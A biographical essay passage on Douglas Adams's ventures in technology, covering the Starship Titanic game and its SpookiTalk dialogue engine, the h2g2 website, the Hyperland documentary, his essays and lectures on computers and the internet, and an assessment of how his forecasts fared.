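The partners first planned a science series called *Life, the Universe, and Evolution*, but no television channel was very interested. They also planned a search engine, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Internet*, which would have needed more money and expertise than they had. Then the publisher Simon & Schuster offered to pay for a CD-ROM game. Popular Science's *The improbable voyage of Starship Titanic, the 1998 Douglas Adams video game* puts the budget at $2 million. The partners accepted the offer and put their other plans aside because, as Creasey told Roberto, there was "lots of cash on the table". Neither he nor Stamp played games, and Creasey later admitted that they knew nothing about them.

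### Starship Titanic and SpookiTalk

The game came from a joke in *Life, the Universe and Everything* about a luxurious spaceship that suffers a "total existence failure" on its maiden voyage. In the game, the ship crashes into the player's house, and the player goes aboard to repair it. Adams admired *Myst*, a popular game in which the player explores a beautiful and almost empty island, but he missed the feeling of "being locked in a conversation with the software" that text adventures had given him, so he filled his ship with robots the player could talk to.

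A team under the software engineer Jason Williams wrote SpookiTalk, the program that ran these conversations. When the player types a remark to one of the robots, SpookiTalk searches the remark for words it recognises and tries to match them to something in that robot's script. A question about war might set off Nobby, the lift attendant, on a long story about a massacre in the desert. The choice of line also depends on the robot's condition. A saboteur has damaged the crew, and each robot has five levels of response, which the player can adjust from a control room. The game then plays an actor's recording of the line. If nothing matches, the robot says that it doesn't understand or changes the subject.

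The writers produced more than 10,000 lines, which took the cast between fourteen and sixteen hours to speak. There were about seven robots, but Neil Richards, one of the writers, pointed out that with five levels each they were really writing for 35. An even split would have given each version of a robot fewer than 300 lines with which to answer anything a player might think of.

SpookiTalk failed when a player asked something the writers had not expected or used a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, although the publicity had promised robots that would talk about anything. It matched patterns and did little to analyse sentence structure, so it could recognise the right word but misinterpret the sentence. CNN's reviewer wished that the robots would remember previous conversations. The plot made things worse because the robots were supposed to be faulty. After a few exchanges the doorman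 would cry "Memory failure!" and become useless until the player adjusted him. A player who got a stupid answer couldn't easily tell whether the fault was part of the story or a failure of the program.

A present-day language model composes its answer one fragment of a word at a time, calculating from the conversation so far which fragment is likely to come next, rather than choosing from a stock of replies. It can therefore deal with questions that nobody foresaw and refer back to what the user said earlier, but it can also make up facts. SpookiTalk could give a wrong answer too, but only one that a comedy writer had written and an actor had performed. Davies, in *Starship Titanic*, quotes a note in which Adams wrote that computers needed to become "more human literate" more than people needed to become computer literate. He was right about the direction, though the method that worked owed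 little to scripts like his.

Adams wrote the script with Richards and brought in Bywater as another co-writer when it stalled. Bywater believed that Adams had promised him the tie-in novel in return, but Adams gave it to the science-fiction writer Robert Sheckley, who needed the money. Sheckley's manuscript was unpublishable, so Terry Jones of Monty Python wrote a new one from Adams's storyline. Jones wrote it naked, according to the publisher's description in Penguin Random House's *Starship Titanic* (2007). Bywater was furious, and his friendship with Adams never fully recovered.

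The game appeared in April 1998, more than six months late. It won a Codie, an American software industry award, and was nominated for a BAFTA, but reviews were mixed. CNN found it "zany" and fun, while IGN gave it 4.9 out of 10. Charles Ardai of *Computer Gaming World* called it a "Myst opportunity". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Starship Titanic* praises its art deco interiors and its funniest moments but finds many of the puzzles arbitrary. Maher, who admires the *Hitchhiker's* game, calls this one "uniquely awful" and thinks the team wasted time on conversation when the rest was barely playable. Emma Westecott, one of the designers, told Popular Science that "we didn't consider the players at all, really".

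*Starship Titanic* sold poorly and lost its backers a lot of money. Adams said he had aimed at the "non-psychopath sector of the market" and discovered that there wasn't one. But at about the same time, 1.5 million people bought *Riven*, the equally peaceful sequel to *Myst*.

### h2g2

In spring 1999 The Digital Village opened h2g2, a website on which the public would write a real guide to life on Earth, and the company soon took the same name. Anyone could register as a "researcher" and post an entry, which went straight into the unedited part of the guide. To get an entry into the Edited Guide, the site's official collection, a researcher submitted it to Peer Review, where other members criticised it. Volunteers called Scouts recommended the entries they liked, and volunteer sub-editors tidied these up. The subjects ranged from *The Simpsons* to spoons. MIT Technology Review's *An Earthly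 Prequel to a Galactic Guide* (2000) reports that when Adams asked about scrambled eggs, researchers told him how to make them and where on Earth to eat them.

Wikipedia, which opened in January 2001, has very different rules. Anyone can change almost any article, usually without registering, and the change appears immediately, though other editors can reverse it. Contributors are supposed to write neutrally, rely on published sources and leave out their own research. On h2g2, entries had to be factual but also original, on the principle that everyone is an expert on something. Researchers could write from experience and make jokes, and their names appeared on their entries. An h2g2 entry was more like a magazine article, and probably closer to the Guide in Adams's books. But articles that anyone can correct are much easier to keep up to date, and Wikipedia soon became much larger than h2g2.

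The site had more than 30,000 registered researchers in 85 countries by September 2000, and Foley reports 55,000 regular members in early 2001. It had offered a mobile phone version since December 1999, because Adams wanted people to be able to look up a café while sitting in it and add a complaint about the waiter. The company hoped to earn money from advertising, subscriptions, phone charges and commission on tickets. It didn't earn enough to survive the dotcom crash, and in January 2001 it sold the site to the BBC.

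h2g2 then went offline for several weeks. Its members moved to a Yahoo! discussion group, where they posted about 1,000 messages a week, and when the BBC reopened the site in March many of them complained about its new rules on moderation and links to other sites. The phone service did not return. Belam (2007), in *Blogging at the BBC*, who worked there, says that the number of staff on h2g2 gradually fell from seven to one and a half. The BBC was more interested in the software, which it named DNA after Adams's initials and used for message boards, a campaigning site and a collection of wartime memories. In 2011 it sold h2g2 to Not Panicking Ltd, a company set up by Stamp and members of the community. The guide was still online in 2026.

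Adams inspired h2g2 but did little of the work. He left for California just as the site was starting, and Roberto gives the credit to Mark Moxon, Jim Lynn and their teams.

### The books he didn't write

Adams never finished another book after he joined The Digital Village, and his interest in computers may be one reason. In January 1984, according to an account in the IF Archive, a library of text games, he said the *Hitchhiker's* game would give him "an excuse for playing around with my computer". The Digital Village later took up years of his time and produced a game that lost money, a website that he didn't run and several projects that never appeared. Maher wishes Adams had written more books like *Last Chance to See* instead.

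Adams saw the company as a way out of a job he had never wanted. In a statement for the 1998 conference *Digital Biota II*, he said that he had enjoyed working with other people in radio, television and theatre until he "accidentally" wrote a best-selling novel. He then had to keep writing more, and after about ten years he was "a little crazed" at the thought of spending his whole working life typing alone in a room and needed "a bit of crop rotation". He was promoting a game at the time, and The Independent's *New to our galaxy* describes him telling a preview audience a similar story about escaping the solitary typewriter.

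The story is still convincing, because his trouble with writing began long before his interest in computers. He was late with his radio scripts in 1979, three years before he bought a word processor. *Mostly Harmless* came out about three years before he joined the company, and his publisher had needed both a minder and Bywater to get him to finish it. Nick Webb describes him as exhausted by writing in the 1990s. Meretzky guessed that Adams enjoyed the *Hitchhiker's* game more than his novels because designing puzzles gave him a break from writing.

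Computers may have given Adams a more enjoyable way to avoid writing a book, but he could get just as badly stuck on a game. *Bureaucracy* was his own idea, but he left other people to write it. *Starship Titanic* needed thousands of lines of dialogue, and he got stuck on those.

The unfinished *Salmon of Doubt* also suggests that Adams had not simply lost interest in books, since he kept returning to the novel and rewriting it. After he died, the editor Peter Guzzardi assembled the published chapters from several versions on Adams's computers. Most of the volume that shares the novel's title consists of short articles, talks and interviews that he had finished, many of them about technology.

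## Explaining technology: broadcasts, essays and lectures, 1990–2001

Explaining technology was much easier for Adams than writing novels because he did not need a finished script. He improvised his best-known lecture. Between 1990 and his death in 2001, he also presented a television film and several radio programmes about computers and wrote newspaper articles about them. His main idea hardly changed in those years. He thought that broadcasting had turned people into a silent audience and that computers would let them answer back.

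### Hyperland

On 21 September 1990 BBC2 showed *Hyperland*, a 50-minute "fantasy documentary" that Adams wrote and starred in. He falls asleep in front of the television and dreams that he takes the set to a rubbish dump because he is tired of programmes he can only watch. There Tom, played by Tom Baker of *Doctor Who*, introduces himself as an agent. Adams asks if he wants fifteen per cent, but Tom is a software agent, a program that finds things and acts on its user's behalf, with a personality the user can adjust.

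Tom shows Adams round hypertext, which is text with links to other text, pictures or sound. Small moving pictures called "micons" lead to clips and interviews, including one with Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s. Dangerous Minds' *Back to the future* also lists Vannevar Bush, an earlier American pioneer, and research at NASA among the film's subjects. Adams was therefore explaining other people's work more than making his own predictions. But when the film went out, few viewers had heard of hypertext, and Tim Berners-Lee was still building the World Wide Web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva.

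Several websites rediscovered *Hyperland* in October 2026, when AI assistants like Tom had become as familiar as hyperlinks. Dorn (2026) wrote that the film foreshadowed both the Web and modern AI assistants. Open Culture (2026) found Tom almost realistic when Adams tells him to be less obsequious, and when he produces Kurt Vonnegut's theory of stories before Adams has finished asking for it. The article also notes that the film says little about AI itself. The AI boom of the 1980s had disappointed many people, and Tom mainly gave a human face to the abstract task of navigating information. He fetches things that people have already made, whereas an assistant in 2026 can also write an essay or a program.

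Tom never tries to sell Adams anything. Kottke (2026), in *Hyperland, a Prescient 1990 TV Show by Douglas Adams*, quotes a description that lists what is missing from Tom's world, including advertising, cybercrime and social-media addicts.

### Microsoft

Microsoft launched Windows 95 on 24 August 1995 with an enormous publicity campaign. The next day *The Guardian* published *Beyond the Hype* (1995), in which Adams argued that Microsoft had only made its operating system more like the Macintosh. The company had apparently paid the Rolling Stones £8 million for "Start Me Up", and Adams expected people installing Windows to remember the line "You make a grown man cry".

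Adams argued mostly from history. Bill Gates had acquired the original PC operating system from a small Seattle company, which called it the Quick and Dirty Operating System. Gates then licensed it to IBM, whose name made it a world standard. Meanwhile, researchers at Xerox had worked out how to control a computer with windows, icons and a mouse, and Apple had brought their ideas to market in the Macintosh. Microsoft then added similar features to its old system piecemeal, as afterthoughts, and Adams said this was why PCs were so hard to set up. He warned that many buyers of Windows 95 would have to spend so much on extra memory and equipment that they might as well buy a Macintosh.

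Adams loved his Macs and judged Windows as a Mac owner would, accusing Microsoft of copying Apple. But for people who already had a PC full of their own files and programs, Windows 95 was an advance, and they had little reason to care who had thought of icons first. His accusation was also awkward because, by his own account, Apple had taken its ideas from Xerox. He had a stronger case when he complained that Microsoft had only copied. He did not think the Macintosh's design was perfect, and he said that a really innovative company would have tried to go beyond it.

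Adams gave a keynote, at Microsoft's invitation, at the company's conference for developers in San Francisco, held from 12 to 14 March 1996. Less than seven months earlier, he had told *Guardian* readers that good design was not one of Microsoft's strengths. The company's announcement, *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* (1996), advertised "an irreverent perspective on the Internet". Attendees paid $1,045 each to learn how to build software for Windows and the Internet.

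### Is There an Artificial God?

Artificial life is the attempt to reproduce evolution and other processes of living things in software. Adams had followed the subject for years. Marks, in *Thoughts*, remembers him visiting the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, in early 1992 to talk to Stuart Kauffman and Chris Langton, leading figures in the field. On 11 September 1998 Adams spoke at *Digital Biota II*, an artificial-life conference at Magdalene College, Cambridge. The announced speakers included Langton, the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Margaret Boden. Adams told the audience that he had settled for a debate because he was anxious about coming and had not expected to have time to prepare, and that he would now debate himself.

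In *Is there an Artificial God?* (1998), Adams began by asking where the idea of a god came from. He suggested that early humans, who made tools, wondered who had made their world of caves, nuts and mammoths, and imagined someone like themselves, only bigger and invisible. They then asked what the world was made for and, because it suited them so well, concluded that it was made for them. Adams compared them to a puddle that finds its hole fits it "staggeringly well", decides the hole was made for it, and goes on believing this as the sun dries it up.

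In *Douglas Adams (1952-2001)*, Dawkins (2001) calls the speech impromptu but says he had heard the puddle analogy more than once, so Adams had evidently practised that part. It is a good joke about evolution, because living things came to fit their surroundings much as water takes the shape of a hole. It works less well against the argument that someone fine-tuned the laws of physics for life, because water fits any hole, while life might be possible only under some laws.

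Adams then described four "ages of sand", each named for something people make from it. With telescopes, which use glass lenses, astronomers found that the Earth was a speck in an enormous universe. Microscopes, which also use lenses, started scientists on the way to discovering that solid matter is almost entirely empty. The silicon chip let people see how very simple processes can produce complicated things. The optical fibre, which carries the Internet, let people communicate in a new way.

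The silicon chip mattered most to this audience. Adams said that scientists since Newton had found out how things worked by taking them apart, but anyone who tries this with a cat ends up with "a non-working cat". Darwin had explained how life could develop without a designer, but hardly anyone sees evolution in everyday life. A computer offers a working model because it follows very simple instructions over and over, starting each round from the result of the last, just as the survivors of one generation become the parents of the next. Adams had not thought this way before he encountered computers in about 1983. He spent a week on the first few chapters of a programming manual, learned to put the letter A on the screen, and wondered what he would have to do for a B.

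He explained the change with a story about two detectives. Reliable witnesses have seen the same man in London and in Santa Fe on the same Tuesday. A nineteenth-century detective can only suppose it was magic, but a twentieth-century detective assumes the man took a plane and sees no mystery, even if he never finds out which plane. Adams expected people who were used to computers to feel the same about the origin of life, even if nobody ever worked out the exact steps.

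Adams's account of why computers make evolution easier to accept is convincing, but he went too far when he said that they demonstrate it "unarguably". A program can prove that simple rules can produce complexity, but a person wrote the program, and the evidence that life on Earth evolved comes from fossils and genes.

The last part of the speech was more surprising, because Adams, an atheist, argued that a god might be a useful fiction. He still thought that a designer explained nothing, because someone would then have to explain the designer. His main example of a useful fiction was money. Nobody can eat a banknote or live in it, and it has value only because people agree that it does, but without money their whole system of co-operation would collapse. A god might be useful in a similar way, because people invent one and behave as if it existed, and their behaviour has real results.

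He took another example from *Man on Earth*, a book by the anthropologist John Reader. Rice farmers in Bali planted according to a religious calendar until the 1970s, when outside advisers gave them pesticides and a different timetable. Harvests rose for two or three years, then fell sharply as the balance between pests and their predators broke down. The farmers went back to the temple calendar and the harvests recovered. Adams also saw some value in feng shui, though he admitted he knew very little about it. He suggested that an architect who asks whether a dragon would be comfortable in a house may design one that suits people, because people have good instincts about how a large animal moves around.

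The weakest step in the argument is the one from money to a god. Money still works when everyone knows that it is a convention and that a banknote is worthless in itself. A god whom people recognise as an invention would probably lose most of its authority, so it is not clear that an openly artificial god could do the job of a real one.

The Balinese calendar has practical benefits that do not depend on religion, since pests run short of food when neighbouring farmers leave their fields empty at the same time. In principle, the farmers could keep the timetable without the temple. Adams thought this was as unrealistic as asking his own society to give up money and co-operate instead, but he gave no evidence that the two cases were alike. The dragon example supports his view a little, because an architect can use the dragon without believing in it. But the dragon only has to help one person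 think, whereas the temple has to get thousands of farmers to work together. This objection does not affect Adams's actual advice, which was more modest: people should find out whether an old fiction was doing anything useful before they throw it out.

### Four kinds of communication

Adams forgot to explain the fourth age of sand until someone in the audience asked. In reply he described four kinds of communication, using the start of a war as his example.

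- **One-to-one:** two people have a conversation. The telephone lets them do this at a distance.
- **One-to-many:** a leader announces that everyone is going to war. Publishing and broadcasting work in this way.
- **Many-to-one:** the crowd shouts back that it is not going. Adams called democracy a "clunky" version of this.
- **Many-to-many:** an argument breaks out in the crowd. According to Adams, no technology could do this on a large scale before the Internet.

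Adams thought that people had too much one-to-many communication. A television viewer who hears about a plane crash in India can only worry, whereas someone who heard about an accident in their village could go and help. He said he had first taken the Internet seriously because of a drinks machine at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. A student who was tired of walking down to an empty machine connected it to the Internet through the building's network, so that people anywhere in the world could check how many Cokes were left. If someone had put in the money but not yet pressed the button, a stranger 5,000 miles away could make the can drop. Carnegie Mellon did have a networked Coke machine, though the detail about the falling can may have been embellished. Adams admitted that it was all very silly, but it was the first time he had seen people "reach back into the world".

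He made the same case to a less friendly audience in *How to Stop Worrying and Learn to Love the Internet* (1999), which *The Sunday Times* published on 29 August. A distinguished journalist had told him on the radio that the Internet was a silly fad, like ham radio in the fifties. Adams replied with three rules about how people react to technology. Whatever exists when they are born seems normal. Anything invented before they turn thirty seems exciting and might provide a career. Anything invented later seems like the beginning of the end of civilisation, until it has been around for ten years and turns out to be all right. Adams himself was an exception to the third rule, since he was 39 when the Web opened to the public and he loved it.

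Adams also made fun of newsreaders for reporting that criminals had planned something "over the Internet", when they never mentioned criminals using the telephone or talking over a cup of tea. Some presenters read out web addresses as if they didn't understand them. In a column that November, which History of Information's *The World Wide Web is the only thing I know of* reproduces in part, Adams complained that "WWW" takes three times as long to say as the name it shortens.

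Adams argued that broadcasting was the exception in history, though critics treated interactive media as the novelty. Before cinema, records, radio and television, performers and their audience were in the same place, and even a silent audience affected the show. He wrote that nobody needed the word "interactive" then, just as nobody yet needs a special word for people with only one head.

He was equally relaxed about trust. When people complained that they could not believe what they read online, he replied that they could not believe everything they heard on the telephone or in a restaurant either. He argued that a large part of the human brain evolved to work out whom to trust, and that the real danger was people switching off their scepticism for newspapers and television, where they could not easily answer back. This was a fair point about newspapers, but the restaurant is a poor comparison,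 because diners can usually see who is talking and a lie told over dinner reaches one table, while a stranger on the Web can pass for a newspaper and reach millions of people.

### How his forecasts fared

In September 1999, Adams repeated many of these ideas in a two-part Radio 4 series, *Internet: the last 20th century battleground* (1999). He told listeners that two billion people would be online in about five years, but there were only about one billion in 2005, and the total did not reach two billion until around 2010. Vestey (1999) misjudged the Internet more seriously in *Net interest*, a review of the first programme for *The Spectator*. He thought of it as a fairly harmless hobby for people who liked shutting themselves in their bedrooms.

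In the *Sunday Times* essay, Adams correctly predicted that constant mobile messaging would spread. He described teenagers in Helsinki who sent each other messages all day, mostly to stay in touch. Pew Research Center later expected more than half the world's population to have access to a mobile phone by the end of 2008, and group chats are now an ordinary part of family life. Adams got the example from *Wired* magazine, but he saw its importance when many of his readers still found mobile phones annoying. He also thought such messages would return people to something like village life, where everybody knew everybody, which describes family group chats well but not public arguments among strangers.

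Interactive media arrived too, though they did not replace older media. People now play games together, publish their own videos and argue with journalists, but they also spend whole evenings watching television series. Adams might have been disappointed that so many people are content just to watch.

His political forecasts were less accurate. At Cambridge in 1998 he said that democratic systems were not very good but would "improve dramatically". He was more careful on the radio a year later, and BBC News' *Hitchhiker's guide to the Internet* (1999) expressed relief that he had not promised a revival of democracy. The improvement has not come. Citizens can organise a campaign or a petition much faster than they could in 1998, but they still choose their governments mainly by voting every few years. A possible reason is that democracy, in Adams's own list, is many-to-one, while the Internet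 is many-to-many. People who can argue with each other more easily do not necessarily give their leaders a clearer answer. He also expected national identity to weaken as people made distant friends who shared their interest in vegetarianism or guns. People did make such friends, but nationalists have found each other online just as easily.

Adams had raised a strong objection to his own optimism twenty years earlier in *Hitchhiker's*, where the Babel fish lets everyone understand everyone else and has caused more wars than anything else in history. The technology writer Jacques Mattheij uses the joke to argue that open communication can set people against each other. Propagandists used to need a printing press or a transmitter, but now they need only an Internet connection. People can also mistake an online echo chamber for the whole world. Lampert (2021), a software developer and devoted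 fan, asked whether Adams had predicted the Internet and reluctantly concluded that he "didn't really get there".

Other admirers give him more credit. Edgar wrote in *Ten years on, can we stop worrying now?* (2009) that everything in the *Sunday Times* essay was still true, but that was before most of the arguments about social media and politics. Arvind Ethan David, a former protégé of Adams, presents him as both a critic of technology and an enthusiast in the 2025 audiobook *Douglas Adams: The Ends of the Earth*. The audiobook and a podcast of the same name use recordings from Adams's own archive, many of which the public had never heard. In the Cautionary Tales podcast episode *Don't Panic! Douglas Adams' Guide to Tomorrow* (2025), David and the economist Tim Harford discuss Adams's warnings about AI, social media and extinction. These warnings are much easier to find in Adams's fiction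 and his work on endangered animals than in his essays on the Internet, where he mostly tells people to stop worrying.

### The last broadcasts and talks

Radio 4 broadcast Adams's last series, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Future*, in October 2000. Its four half-hour programmes covered music, publishing, broadcasting and how they were merging. The Christian Science Monitor's *Douglas Adams and The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Future* reports that people in the three industries had once asked him how computers would affect them. He said they were like three rivers asking how the Atlantic Ocean would affect them. People kept mistaking the computer for a better version of something they already had, first a calculator, then a typewriter, then a television with a typewriter stuck on the front. Adams more or less took the side of Napster, a service people were using to copy music without paying,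 but he did not offer his own books for free. He also raised the age limit in his rules from thirty to thirty-five.

The comedian Mitch Benn reviewed the series' predictions in BBC Radio 4's *Did Douglas Get It Right?* (2015), and Radio Clash's blog post *The Hitchhiker's Guide To The Future* (2015) also checked them. Adams was right that new media would not destroy old ones without a very good reason, since vinyl records and paper books survived. He was also right to doubt that television drama with votes and alternative plots would catch on. One of his guests, the writer Muriel Gray, thought that electronic books would only be a novelty. The series dismissed Internet video as terrible, less than five years before YouTube launched. Radio Clash was most alarmed by a conversation about paint that could listen, in which nobody mentioned privacy.

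Adams was still cheerful about such devices the next spring, when he gave a keynote in San Francisco to engineers who put computers inside other products. In the advance publicity, CMP Media's *Real-Time Java Technology and Life in a Digital World Are Keynote Topics* (2001), he said that George Orwell had foreseen one Big Brother but nobody had foreseen millions of Little Brothers "all working for us". Small computers did arrive in people's homes and pockets, but many of them also collect data about their owners for companies. California had power shortages that year, and Techdirt's *Hitchhikers Guide To Technology* reports that Adams opened his speech on 10 April by praising a region so advanced that "it sometimes even has electricity".

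That spring he also gave a talk called *Parrots, the Universe and Everything* to 800 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, about the endangered animals in *Last Chance to See*. He said lemurs survived only in Madagascar because monkeys, which were cleverer and more interested in twigs, had driven them out everywhere else. Then, 1,500 years ago, "startling advances in twig technology" brought monkeys, by which he meant human beings, to Madagascar by boat. He told the student newspaper, the Daily Nexus, that banging people around the head with a serious subject only made them put their heads somewhere else, and that it was better to entertain them and let them work it out for themselves.

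Adams died of a heart attack in a Santa Barbara gym on 11 May 2001, aged 49. Whenever Dawkins had trouble with a computer, he used to e-mail Adams, and he often got a clear and funny answer within minutes. Dawkins learned of the death the next morning, when he logged in to read his e-mail.
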